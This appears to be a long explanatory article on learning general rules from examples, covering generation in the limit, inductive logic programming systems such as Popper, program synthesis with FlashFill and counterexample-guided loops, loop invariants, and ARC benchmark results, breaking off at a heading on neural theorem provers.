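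In other families, the examples may not guarantee any new member. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method handles these using critical sets. A set on the list is critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier set on the list that also contains them. The target eventually becomes critical and stays so, because each earlier set that doesn't contain the whole target is ruled out once a member it lacks appears as an example. Of any two critical sets, the later one lies inside the earlier one. At step t, the algorithm picks a new number from the last critical set among the first t sets on the list. Once t is large enough, that set is the target or a part of it, so the output is valid, although the algorithm never identifies which critical set is the target.

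For the family of sets that leave out at most one number, listed with "all numbers" first, the method outputs the second-smallest number not yet seen. After 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, it outputs 6. If the target leaves out k, every number below k eventually appears. From then on, k is the smallest unseen number, so the method skips it. If the target is the set of all numbers, every output is valid.

The theorem does not extend to every family. If the target can be any infinite set of whole numbers, a teacher can defeat any generator by never presenting a number that the generator has already output. The numbers the teacher presents form an infinite set, and every output is either outside it or already seen. In *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) proved, with a proof checked in Lean, that generation is possible exactly when each set can be assigned a suitable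 finite subset, called a witness. For any finite sample, the sets that contain the sample and whose witnesses lie within it must, if there are any, have infinitely many members in common. Unlike a telltale, a witness need not single out its set, since the generator only needs new numbers that all the remaining candidates share. Li and colleagues also cite two families that each allow generation although their union does not.

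Contaminated data can make even small families difficult. *GenLimitLib* (2026), a library of Lean proofs on this subject, covers a model in which a generator's own outputs can reappear among its examples, as text by language models does on the web. In one version of the task, the generator must name a set from the family that lies inside the target. Every finite family is identifiable from clean examples, but with contaminated examples there is a family of three sets on which every deterministic generator fails. That family comes from *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (2026), which used it as a counterexample for generators that remember only their last guess.

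Generation also loses breadth. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may draw on ever thinner parts of the target, and they compare this with mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a narrow range of outputs. Before it has narrowed its candidates enough, the algorithm has the opposite fault and outputs invalid strings, which they compare with hallucination. Some loss of breadth is unavoidable, because if the range of possible outputs eventually matched the unseen part of the target exactly, combining it with the examples would solve the identification problem. In the family with at most one exception, the rule that always skips the smallest unseen number doesn't need to determine whether that number belongs to the target, but a generator with full breadth would.

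## How does inductive logic programming turn examples into rules?

Inductive logic programming (ILP) tries to learn what defines a set and express it as logical rules that people can read. The generators that Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied, by contrast, can produce new members of a set without stating what defines it. ILP systems can sometimes find a rule from fewer than ten examples, but only because the user supplies a good deal of knowledge in advance and restricts which rules the system considers.

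### Clauses and the learning task

An ILP system writes its rules as clauses. A clause consists of a conclusion and a list of conditions, with an arrow between them that means "if". For example:

last(A, B) ← reverse(A, C), first(C, B)

Each of the three parts is a literal, which applies a relation to some objects. The capital letters are variables, so the clause means that for all A, B and C, if reversing the list A gives C and the first element of C is B, then B is the last element of A. A learned clause with variables is therefore a law. This one covers infinitely many lists, even if the system learned it from only two. A clause can also be a fact about named objects, such as father(henry, jane). A set of clauses is a logic program, which a computer can run to work out what follows from them.

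The system receives positive and negative examples, along with background knowledge written as a logic program. It has to find a program that, together with the background knowledge, entails all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, illustrate the task with a family. The background knowledge is that Henry is Jane's father, that Jane is the mother of John and Alice, and that X is Y's grandfather if X is the father of one of Y's parents. The positive examples are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. The negative examples are that John is Henry's grandfather and that Alice is John's. The background knowledge does not yet entail the positive examples, because nothing in it implies that Jane is anyone's parent. One solution is

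parent(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)

or "every mother is a parent". The examples are about grandfathers, but the background knowledge connects grandfathers with parents, so the system can arrive at a law about parents.

An ILP system can satisfy the definition of the task without generalising, for example by returning the two facts "Henry is John's grandfather" and "Henry is Alice's grandfather". This case listing reproduces the labels of the given examples but provides no rule that extends to new ones. Without the negative examples, "everyone is everyone's grandfather" would also satisfy the definition. The system therefore needs a further principle for choosing between these extremes.

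### The least general generalisation

One such principle is to generalise no further than the examples require. Gordon Plotkin worked out how to do this in 1970. Sammut's *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* traces the idea to a suggestion by R. J. Popplestone. Theorem provers already used unification, which finds the most general expression that is an instance of two given expressions. Popplestone thought its opposite might help with induction. J. C. Reynolds discovered this opposite operation at about the same time.

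Suppose that we have two examples:

likes(ann, mother(ann))
likes(bob, mother(bob))

Here the term mother(ann) refers to Ann's mother. Plotkin's method compares the two expressions position by position. Where they have the same symbol, it keeps the symbol and compares the symbol's arguments. Where they differ, it puts in a variable, using the same variable wherever the same pair of terms appears again.

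1. Both examples begin with "likes", so the result does too.
2. In the first position, "ann" meets "bob". They differ, so the method replaces the pair with X.
3. In the second position, "mother" meets "mother", so the method keeps it and looks inside.
4. Inside, "ann" meets "bob" again, so the method uses X again.

The result is likes(X, mother(X)), or "everyone likes their own mother". If step 4 had introduced a new variable, the result would have been likes(X, mother(Y)), or "everyone likes everyone's mother". This second rule also covers both examples, but it adds claims without evidence, such as that Ann likes Bob's mother. The method's result is called the least general generalisation because any other expression of this form that covers both examples also covers everything that likes(X, mother(X)) covers.

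Even the least general rule can go far beyond the examples, as when two people were enough for a law about everybody. If a third example is that Cal likes Dan's mother, the method generalises to "everyone likes everyone's mother", and if a fourth is that Eve likes chess, it generalises to "everyone likes everything". The method never checks whether a generalisation is plausible, and it cannot express that the examples might fall under two separate rules.

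Background knowledge makes the calculation much harder. Plotkin extended his method to generalise relative to a set of known facts, but Muggleton points out in *Inverse Entailment and Progol* (1995) that with n facts and m examples, the resulting clause can have (n + 1)^m literals. A hundred facts and five examples could produce a clause with more than ten billion literals. If the background knowledge contains rules as well as facts, there may be no finite clause.

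### Inverse entailment

Muggleton treated induction as deduction in reverse. Deduction derives an example e from background knowledge B and a hypothesis H. An ILP system is given B and e and must find H. B and H entail e exactly when B and not-e entail not-H, so the system assumes that the example is false, derives the facts that follow from this assumption and B, and negates the result. This gives the bottom clause, the most specific clause that explains the example. The search can then start from this clause and consider only more general ones.

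Muggleton and De Raedt give a small case. The background knowledge is that Jef is a parent of Paul and Ann, that Paul is male and that Ann is female. The example is that Jef is a father. The most specific explanation is

father(jef) ← parent(jef, ann), parent(jef, paul), female(ann), male(paul)

The system can now drop conditions and replace names with variables. One result is father(F) ← parent(F, C), or "every parent is a father". This is false of mothers, but the system cannot learn the correct definition from this example because the background knowledge does not include the fact that Jef is male. A rule that required a father to be male would therefore not entail that Jef is a father. The choice of background facts is as much a part of the system's inductive bias as any explicit preference among rules.

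Bottom clauses can be very large, and a system may have to build one for each example. The method also has trouble with recursive rules, which refer to themselves, such as "a list contains only even numbers if its first element is even and the rest of the list contains only even numbers". Systems that use the method usually build a program one clause at a time, so they need examples of both the recursive step and the simplest case, where the recursion stops. In this rule, the simplest case is the empty list.

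### How one failure rules out many rules

Searching for whole programs avoids the problem with recursion, but there are a great many programs to search. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2026) count the rules that a system can build from eight simple relations, such as "odd", "length" and "less than". If each rule has at most four literals and four variables, there are at least 3,183,545 rules. A program can contain any combination of these rules, so there are at least 2^3,183,545 programs.

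A search is practical only if each test eliminates many programs. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, used this idea to build Popper, a system named after Karl Popper. Popper generates a program, tests it on the examples and, if the program fails, adds constraints that exclude related programs.

The constraints depend on an ordering by generality. Adding a condition to a clause makes it more specific, because it then covers the same cases or fewer. Adding a clause to a program makes it more general. If a program doesn't cover a positive example, no more specific program covers it either, and if a program covers a negative example, every more general program covers it too.

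Cropper and Morel demonstrate the loop on the task of finding the last element of a list. The positive examples are that "a" is the last letter of "laura" and "e" the last letter of "penelope". The negative examples are that "m" is the last letter of "emma" and "e" the last letter of "james". Their hypothesis space contains eight programs.

| Program tested: B is the last element of A if… | Result | Programs ruled out |
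|---|---|---|
| B is the first element of A | Too specific: misses both positive examples | Two that add conditions to this rule |
| B is the second element of A | Too general: covers both positive examples, but also "m" for "emma" | Two that add another clause to this rule |
| B is the first element of A reversed | Covers both positive examples and neither negative one | None, because the search ends |

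Three tests were enough for eight programs. In a realistic task the learner can skip far more tests, because a short rule has an enormous number of longer versions.

The second test also shows how much can depend on one negative example. The second and last letters are the same in both "laura" and "penelope", so the rule "B is the second element" fits both positive examples. Without "emma", the search would have stopped there and returned a false law.

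Popper compares programs using Plotkin's subsumption test, which is simpler than entailment, because no algorithm can decide in general whether one clause entails another. One clause subsumes another if we can substitute terms for its variables so that all its literals appear in the other clause. A clause entails every clause it subsumes, but it can also entail clauses it does not subsume. For example, "if x is a number, so is x + 1" entails "if x is a number, so is x + 2", because we can apply the first rule twice. It does not subsume the second rule, because no substitution makes all its literals appear there. Popper therefore excludes fewer programs than it logically could, but it does not mistakenly exclude a correct one when the examples are correctly labelled.

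Some rules can be excluded before the system looks at any examples. Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna's program Shrinker uses the background knowledge to find conditions that can never both hold, such as "B is odd" and "B is even", and redundant conditions, such as "B is an integer" in a rule that already includes "B is odd". In the best cases, ten seconds of this preparation cut the learning time from more than ten hours to two seconds. The method treats anything absent from the background facts as false, so if the facts are incomplete, two conditions may seem incompatible only because nobody recorded an object that meets both.

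### Short rules and wrong labels

Many programs may fit the same examples, and Popper returns one with the fewest literals. This preference can be justified in the same way as Solomonoff's prior. If we give a hypothesis H the prior probability 2^−L, where L is its length in bits, then Bayes' rule for evidence E becomes

−log₂ P(H | E) = L − log₂ P(E | H) + a constant.

Apart from the constant, the right-hand side is the length of a message that states the hypothesis and then uses it to describe the data as briefly as possible. As Muggleton and De Raedt note, the hypothesis that gives the shortest message is therefore the most probable. The argument assumes the prior, so it does not show that short rules are more often true. Length also depends on the vocabulary. The rule for the last element is short because the background knowledge already includes "reverse".

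A learner that prefers short programs may still list the cases instead of finding a general rule. Two facts about "laura" and "penelope" would take two literals, while the correct rule takes three. Popper found the rule because the hypothesis space in the demonstration contained no facts about particular words. With a hundred positive examples, a list would take a hundred literals, and a preference for short programs would be enough to select the rule.

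The second part of the message, the description of the data, makes it possible to tolerate noise. The 2020 version of Popper could not tolerate it. If someone had wrongly entered "a is the last letter of emma" as a negative example, the system would have discarded the correct rule and every more general one. Under Haldane's rule, too, a single exception rules out a law. A later system called MaxSynth minimises the number of literals in the program plus the number of training examples it gets wrong. A rule with four literals and five errors scores 9, which is better than the 12 for a rule with twelve literals and no errors.

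Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, replaced this simple sum with a calculation of the message's length in bits. They illustrate it with the numbers 0 to 9. The numbers 2 and 5 are positive examples, 3 is a negative example, and the candidate rule is "x belongs if x is prime". The message takes 17.5 bits:

- 2 bits name the relation "prime". Of the 16 background facts, 4 are about primes, and log₂(16/4) = 2. Relations with fewer facts cost more.
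- 10.1 bits give the rule's estimated error rates and the number of examples it covers.
- 2 bits identify which three of the four primes below 10 appear among the examples.
- 3.4 bits give the labels of those three numbers, one of which the rule gets wrong.

The third item penalises rules that cover too much. A rule that covered all ten numbers would need 6.9 bits there instead of 2, because there are 120 ways to choose three numbers from ten. MaxSynth's score has no such penalty. Under it, the prime rule scores 3, for two literals and one error, which is worse than the 2 an empty program scores for missing two positive examples.

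Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the two scores on 30 standard datasets, even after adding 10% to 50% random noise, or on naturally noisy data about Alzheimer's drugs. With few examples, the new score was significantly more accurate at all eight sample sizes from 1 to 500, and the average gain was largest, at 6.8 percentage points, with a single example. The preference for more general relations made a significant difference only in that case. With unbalanced examples, the new score was more accurate on average in all 12 comparisons, including those in which every example was positive, and significantly so in 11.

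Most of these tests compared scores, not complete learning systems. For each task, Sharma and colleagues generated 10,000 random programs and used each score to select the best one. In an actual search, they approximated the calculation because the full version is too complex for the solver they used. The approximation kept its advantage when all the examples had the same label, but it is not guaranteed to find the best program. The user also has to choose a prior for the error rates, which MaxSynth does not require.

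### What exact learning costs

The number of variables in a law largely determines how hard the law is to learn. The law "If x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z" has three variables. In *Learning First Order Universal Horn Expressions*, Khardon worked out how the effort needed for exact learning grows with the number of variables. His result covers clauses with at most one conclusion and no function symbols such as "mother".

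The learner can ask a teacher two types of question. In a membership question, the learner describes a small world, with a finite set of objects and the facts that hold among them, and asks whether the law is true in it. In an equivalence question, the learner presents its current hypothesis and asks whether it is correct. If it is not, the teacher replies with a world in which the hypothesis and the law disagree. If the teacher says yes, the learner knows that the hypothesis is correct in every world, which no finite set of examples can establish. The model therefore measures how much work it takes to find a law when someone else can confirm it.

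If a universal law with k variables is false in some world, at most k objects are enough to show it, because a single assignment of objects to the variables breaks the law. Removing the other objects leaves the law false, and removing objects from a world in which a law is true never makes it false. When the teacher supplies a large counterexample, the learner can therefore reduce it to at most k objects by removing objects one at a time and asking after each removal whether the law is still false.

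Khardon's algorithm then learns the law exactly. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the number of clauses and relations, but it can grow as fast as k^k, where k is the number of variables, partly because the learner has to consider the ways different variables may refer to the same object. The running time also includes a factor of n^k, where n is the number of objects in the largest counterexample, because checking a clause means trying every assignment of objects to variables.

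| Variables (k) | k^k | Assignments to check with 100 objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 million |
| 6 | 46,656 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10^20 |

These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and Khardon left open whether a better one could avoid this growth. If the teacher can also say whether a particular clause follows from the law, the factor n^k disappears from the running time, but k^k remains. Practical ILP systems usually limit the number of variables per rule. For example, the random programs in Sharma and colleagues' experiments had at most six.

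Most learners have only a sample of cases and no teacher who can answer equivalence questions. Muggleton and De Raedt report Kietz's result that some classes of single, non-recursive rules are not even PAC-learnable. The rule "X is male if X is somebody's brother" is a simple example of the problematic kind, because X may have any number of siblings. Cohen showed that limiting this number makes accurate prediction possible, though the learner may have to use a hypothesis from outside the class.

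Weaker guarantees are available even for infinite domains. Belle and Juba's *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* describes a method that answers questions about particular objects as though it had learned a rule, without ever writing the rule down. It can treat a universal clause as supported after checking it for finitely many names, because all the names that appear in neither the background knowledge nor the questions behave alike. The clause then probably holds in all but a small fraction ε of the situations from which the examples came. These fractions add up when a system combines rules, so an answer that depends on ten rules that each fail in 1% of situations may be wrong in up to 10% of them.

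### Language models as rule proposers

A language model can replace the part of an ILP system that generates candidates. *ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a system that otherwise follows Popper's loop. The model receives the background knowledge, the examples and a list of permitted relations, and proposes three programs. The logic programming system SWI-Prolog then runs each program on all the examples. If none fits, the next prompt includes the best attempt, some of the examples it got wrong and a note on whether it was too general or too specific. If a clause covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps it and prompts the model for more clauses to cover the remaining positive examples. The loop runs for up to 20 rounds. Once a program fits, the model proposes simpler versions, and ALBI keeps the simplest one that still passes the tests.

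Benterki and colleagues used 30 tasks from Popper's own test suite, including list programs, the rules of games and robot planning. They ran each task once with the original names of the relations and once with meaningless labels, so that "parent" might become "p1", except that they ran Popper only once because its search does not depend on names. All the systems found a program that fitted the examples in all 30 tasks, under both conditions.

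| System | Rounds, original names | Rounds, anonymised | Average time, original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 6.8 | – | 82 seconds |
| ALBI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 seconds |
| ALBI with GPT 5.4 Pro | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 seconds |
| ALBI with Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 seconds |

The models needed few attempts, although they did not receive the limits on variables and rule length that Popper uses to restrict its search. They still took 4 to 20 times as long as Popper overall because each round was slow. On one difficult task, flipping a row of cells, Popper needed ten rounds and nearly 20 minutes, while ALBI needed one or two rounds. Popper has the theoretical advantage that an unsuccessful search of its whole hypothesis space proves no program there fits, whereas a language model may simply miss a program that does.

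The anonymised tasks are good evidence that the models did not depend on familiar names. The models could still have relied partly on memory, because the test suite is public and the structure of each task stayed the same. The success rate was perfect, but the programs varied in quality. On one task about arrangements of shapes, ALBI found a two-rule program in 4 rounds with the original names, but needed 11 rounds and seven rules with anonymised ones. Both count as successes because Benterki and colleagues counted a task as solved when the program fitted all the given examples. They did not measure accuracy on new examples.

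A task called "andersen" shows why this matters. The system must learn, from positive examples alone, the rules of a standard analysis that works out which memory locations each pointer in a computer program may refer to. With Gemini, ALBI produced the four textbook rules in a single round. Popper found rules that fitted the examples only because of coincidences in the background facts and would fail on larger programs. With GPT 5.4 Pro, the simplification step changed a correct rule into a shorter, incorrect one. The new rule still covered every positive example, so without negative examples the mistake could not be detected.

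## How does program synthesis get from examples to a program right on every input?

The examples in the "andersen" task could not show that the shortened rule was wrong. Catching such errors requires a description of what the program should do on inputs outside the examples. Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of its task. If the description is a few examples, the user has to judge whether the program is right on other inputs. If it is a specification, a formula that defines the acceptable outputs for every input, a computer can sometimes prove that the program is right on every input.

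### FlashFill

Microsoft added Flash Fill to Excel in 2013. The user types the desired output for a row or two, and Excel writes a small program that fills in the rest. In a review of the field, Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call it a first mass-market product of this kind. Its design goes back to *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011). Gulwani had studied how people ask for help on Excel forums and found that they mostly give examples.

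In one forum thread, a user wanted to extract phone numbers from rows such as "John DOE 3 Data [TS]865-000-0000". An expert's first program took the 12 characters after the bracket, but failed on a row without a bracket. The second found the first hyphen and took three characters to its left and eight to its right. It failed on a row beginning "A GEDA-MARY 100MG 865-001-0020", where it would return "EDA-MARY 100". The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters, and worked on the whole spreadsheet.

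FlashFill replaces the expert with a search through a small programming language. A program in this language joins pieces of text, each either fixed or a part of the input. It can locate a part by counting characters or by the text on either side, such as "from the first number to the end". The language also has loops for repetition and conditions for columns that mix several formats.

Even in a small language, a great many programs fit one example. Suppose the user wants to extract "706" from "425-706-7709", and the next row is "1-510-220-5586".

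| Program | Output for 425-706-7709 | Output for 1-510-220-5586 |
|---|---|---|
| The second number | 706 | 510 |
| The second-to-last run of letters or digits | 706 | 220 |
| Everything between the first and last hyphens | 706 | 510-220 |
| Always "706" | 706 | 706 |

The program that always prints "706" is a case listing, and the others are general rules that disagree about the new row.

FlashFill first computes the set of all programs in its language that fit the example, apart from some with complicated loops. Listing them one by one would take too long, but they share most of their parts. A 12-character output can be split into consecutive pieces in 2^11 = 2,048 ways, but there are only 78 possible pieces, counted by where they start and end. FlashFill finds the ways to produce each piece and stores them as arrows in a diagram, so that every path from the start of the output to its end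 is a program. For a second example, it builds a second diagram and keeps the programs that appear in both.

If no program appears in both, FlashFill sorts the examples into groups and looks for a condition that tells the groups apart. It tries to use as few groups as possible because, as Gulwani points out, giving every example its own group would always fit the examples but would not generalise.

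The system then ranks the programs that fit the examples, favouring simple ones, and runs the top-ranked program on the remaining rows. It can also point out rows where these programs disagree, so that the user can supply the answer. The prototype usually needed one to four rounds of examples, and each round took less than a tenth of a second.

None of this guarantees that the chosen program is right on the next row. For a spreadsheet, that may not matter much, because the user can look through the rows. The expert's last program accepted any characters around the hyphens, while a stricter one would accept only digits, but both may give the same output on every row the user has. The difference matters when a program will run on inputs nobody will inspect.

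### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Suppose we want a program P that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. We can specify the result without explaining how to compute it: for every x and y, P(x, y) must be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, searches for a program that meets such a specification. *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes the procedure as a loop between two components:

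1. The synthesiser proposes a program that meets the specification on a finite set of inputs.
2. The verifier searches for any input on which the program violates the specification.
3. If no such input exists, the program is correct and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the verifier returns a counterexample, the synthesiser adds it to the set, and the loop returns to step 1.

The verifier is typically a SAT or SMT solver, which determines whether any values make a formula true. It receives the formula "P violates the specification on input (x, y)". If no values make this formula true, P is right on every input. The solver establishes this by reasoning about the formula rather than trying each input in turn.

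To find a program that computes the maximum of x and y, the synthesiser could first try x, y, the constants 0 and 1, and x + y, in that order. It would then try programs with a condition, starting with those that compare x and y.

| Round | Proposed program | Counterexample (x, y) | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
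| 4 | x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | if x ≥ y then x, else y | none | – | – |

In round 5, the verifier checks two cases. If x ≥ y, the output is x, which is at least as large as both numbers. If x < y, the output is y, which is larger than x. Every pair of numbers falls under one of these cases, so the program is correct for infinitely many inputs after only four examples.

This is not the only program that fits the four examples. "If x ≥ 1 then x, else y" also fits them, but wrongly returns 1 for the pair (1, 2). If the synthesiser had proposed it, the verifier would have found that pair or another counterexample, and the loop would have continued. The examples guide the search, but the verifier provides the guarantee. The ILP system Popper also uses failed programs to narrow its search, but it tests programs only on the examples it has.

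The guarantee also covers only what the specification requires. Without the requirement that the output equal x or y, the verifier would have accepted x + y in round 4, because the sum of two non-negative whole numbers is never smaller than either of them.

### When the loop must end

Each counterexample rules out the program that failed on it, since all later proposals must handle that input correctly. With a thousand candidate programs, the loop therefore ends within a thousand rounds, either with a correct program or with proof that no candidate is correct. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) confirms that the loop is guaranteed to end for finite classes of candidates but not for infinite ones, and adds that even a finite search may be too slow.

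A search through infinitely many candidates can miss a correct program that is among them. Suppose the program should answer "yes" for every whole number, and the candidates are "always yes" and, for each n, "yes up to n". A synthesiser that always picks the narrowest program that fits the examples so far will propose "yes up to 0", receive the counterexample 1, propose "yes up to 1", receive 2, and continue forever. Gold's learner had the same problem when the candidates were an infinite set and ever larger finite parts of it.

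The synthesiser can avoid this problem by always proposing the first program on a numbered list that fits all the examples so far, as a learner with labelled examples does. If a correct program is in 1,000th place, at most 999 others can fail before the synthesiser reaches it. This assumes that the verifier always gives an answer, which no verifier can do for every program that contains loops. If the list contains no correct program, the search may still never end.

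Candidate programs with real-valued settings cannot all be listed. *Counterexample Guided Synthesis of Switched Controllers for Reach-While-Stay Properties* (2015) addresses this for programs that control physical systems. Its method requires candidates to meet each condition by a small margin, so every counterexample excludes a small ball of settings around the failed candidate. Because the range of settings is limited, finitely many balls cover it. However, the search may reject a controller that meets the original conditions but not by the required margin.

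A more helpful verifier does not necessarily make more problems solvable. Jha and Seshia (2014) showed in *Are There Good Mistakes?* that the loop can learn the same families of programs whether the verifier returns the smallest counterexample or an arbitrary one. If the verifier returns only counterexamples within a bound set by earlier examples, the loop can learn some new families but can no longer learn some others.

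### Loop invariants

A verifier needs extra help with loops, because a loop can run any number of times. Take a program that clears an array of n cells, numbered from 0:

- Set i to 0.
- While i is less than n, set cell i to zero and add 1 to i.

We want to prove that all n cells are zero at the end, whatever n is. The usual solution is to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. Here we can use "every cell before position i is zero", or ∀j (0 ≤ j < i → a[j] = 0), where a[j] is the content of cell j.

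A learner can look for invariants in records of the program's runs. If the array starts as 5, 2, 7, the successive states are:

- i = 0: 5, 2, 7
- i = 1: 0, 2, 7
- i = 2: 0, 0, 7
- i = 3: 0, 0, 0

Many universal statements fit these four states. A verifier uses three checks, which *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) describes as finite, to find which statements hold in every run and are useful. The statement must be true when the loop starts. If it is true before a pass, it must be true afterwards. When the loop ends, it must imply the result we want.

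| Statement that fits the run | Result of the checks |
|---|---|
| Every cell from position i onwards is nonzero | Fails at the start for an array that already contains a zero |
| i is at most 3 | Fails during a pass on a longer array, when i goes from 3 to 4 |
| Cell 0 is zero once i is at least 1 | True in every run, but does not imply that the other cells are zero |
| Every cell before position i is zero | Passes all three |

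The last statement is true when i is 0, because there are no cells before position i. Each pass clears cell i and then adds 1 to i, so if the statement is true before a pass, it is also true afterward. The loop ends when i reaches n, so every cell before position n is then zero. This is a proof by mathematical induction on the number of passes, and it covers arrays of every length.

*Quantifiers on Demand* (2021) explains that programs whose memory has no fixed size need invariants that contain "for every", which are much harder to find and check than statements about a few variables. One common technique replaces the quantifier with an extra variable j, whose value is arbitrary and never changes. For example, the verifier proves that if j is less than i, cell j is zero. Since the proof assumes nothing else about j, it holds for every cell before i. Several methods fix the number of such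 variables in advance, which restricts the laws they can find.

*Learning Universally Quantified Invariants of Linear Data Structures* (2013) presents a system that learns quantified invariants of arrays and lists from samples of program runs. It represents a law as an automaton, a simple machine that reads an array from left to right together with markers for the quantified positions. Some automata express laws that a solver cannot reliably check, such as laws about the exact distance between two positions. The system replaces such an automaton with the most specific checkable one that covers at least the same arrays. Like Plotkin's least general generalisation, this step generalises only as much as necessary. The three checks then determine whether the law holds.

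Language models now do much of the guessing. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, a model proposes an invariant, an SMT solver makes the three checks, and any counterexample goes into the next prompt. With reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, this method solved all 133 problems in Code2Inv, a standard set of small programs. Those programs mostly manipulate a few whole-number variables, so the result is little evidence of whether the method can find quantified laws over arrays.

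*LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) found that models often need many attempts to produce a correct invariant. Wrong attempts waste time but don't make the final result less reliable, because the solver rejects them. *Quokka* (2025) therefore measures whether the models' invariants make verification faster. A correct invariant can be too weak to help, like the statement about cell 0, because the verifier must still do nearly all of the proof.

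### ARC: a few examples and no specification

François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that each of the roughly 1,000 tasks uses a different rule, although the rules share some concepts. The tasks draw on basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry, so specialised knowledge helps little. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, crowd-workers averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. For 99% of the evaluation tasks, at least one of about ten workers found the answer.

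A synthesiser can test a program on the example pairs, but it has no specification to give to a verifier. Suppose each example contains two shapes and the output keeps only the larger one, which is always on the left. "Keep the larger shape" and "keep the left shape" both fit every example. If the larger shape in the test grid is on the right, the two programs give different outputs, and the examples don't show which one is intended.

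In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how far program search can go without a neural network. Their system, AlexNot, ranks programs by how well they compress the examples, as ILP's message-length scores do. It scored 13.33% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original set, at $0.000035 per task. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's competition, it reached 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard.

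Language models write much better candidates. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open-weight model independently write and test transformation programs, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, with four graphics processors, no internet access and a twelve-hour limit. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the competition with 91.25% on its private tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

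ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with small games that come without rules or a stated goal. Players are scored on how many actions they need compared with people new to the game. A learner can gather its own evidence in these games, because each action tests its current idea of the rules. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's mechanism as a program, check its predictions against everything that had happened so far, revise it and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method and 13.33% without it. The higher score includes second attempts, at a higher effort setting, at games where the first attempt scored below 80.

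By November 2026, the leading models scored close to the maximum on all three benchmarks, at least when run with favourable software. The scores in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except those in the last column, which Faisal reports. The standard setup carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapted setups also keep its earlier reasoning.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, adapted | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
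|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

### What a high score shows about rule learning

A high score on unseen ARC puzzles is hard to explain without some kind of rule learning. Each answer is a whole grid, and with ten colours even a 10 × 10 grid can be filled in 10^100 ways, so a random guess will almost never be right. Each puzzle also has its own rule, so memorised answers to earlier puzzles do not help.

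The form the learned rule takes is less clear. Vakde trained a small neural network to produce the output grids without writing a program, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2, recorded the mechanics of ARC-AGI-3 games as logical rules in its own shorthand, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it must have worked out what mattered from very little evidence.

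Low scores are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level on the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so its low score had come more from losing earlier information than from being unable to find the rules.

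ARC also grades answers rather than rules. If the intended rule is "keep the larger shape" and the larger shape in the test grid happens to be on the left, "keep the left shape" earns full marks. People design the puzzles, so a solver does well if it prefers the same rules as people do. This inductive bias is useful for working with people, but it doesn't guarantee finding the right rule in domains where nobody chose the rule with a human solver in mind. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing advocate of symbolic methods, welcomed Astra's explicit models of the games but wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the key question is how robust the ability is. If a solver writes its rules as programs, researchers can begin to test this by running the programs on new grids, such as one with the larger shape on the right.

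## What do neural theorem provers learn, and what do they prove?

Researchers use the name "neural theorem prover" for two kinds of system. One kind, which Rocktäschel and Riedel introduced in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017), learns general rules from examples in a database and uses them as premises, without proving them, to derive facts about particular people or places. The other kind is a language model that writes proofs of general mathematical laws for a program such as Lean to check.

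### Matching symbols by similarity

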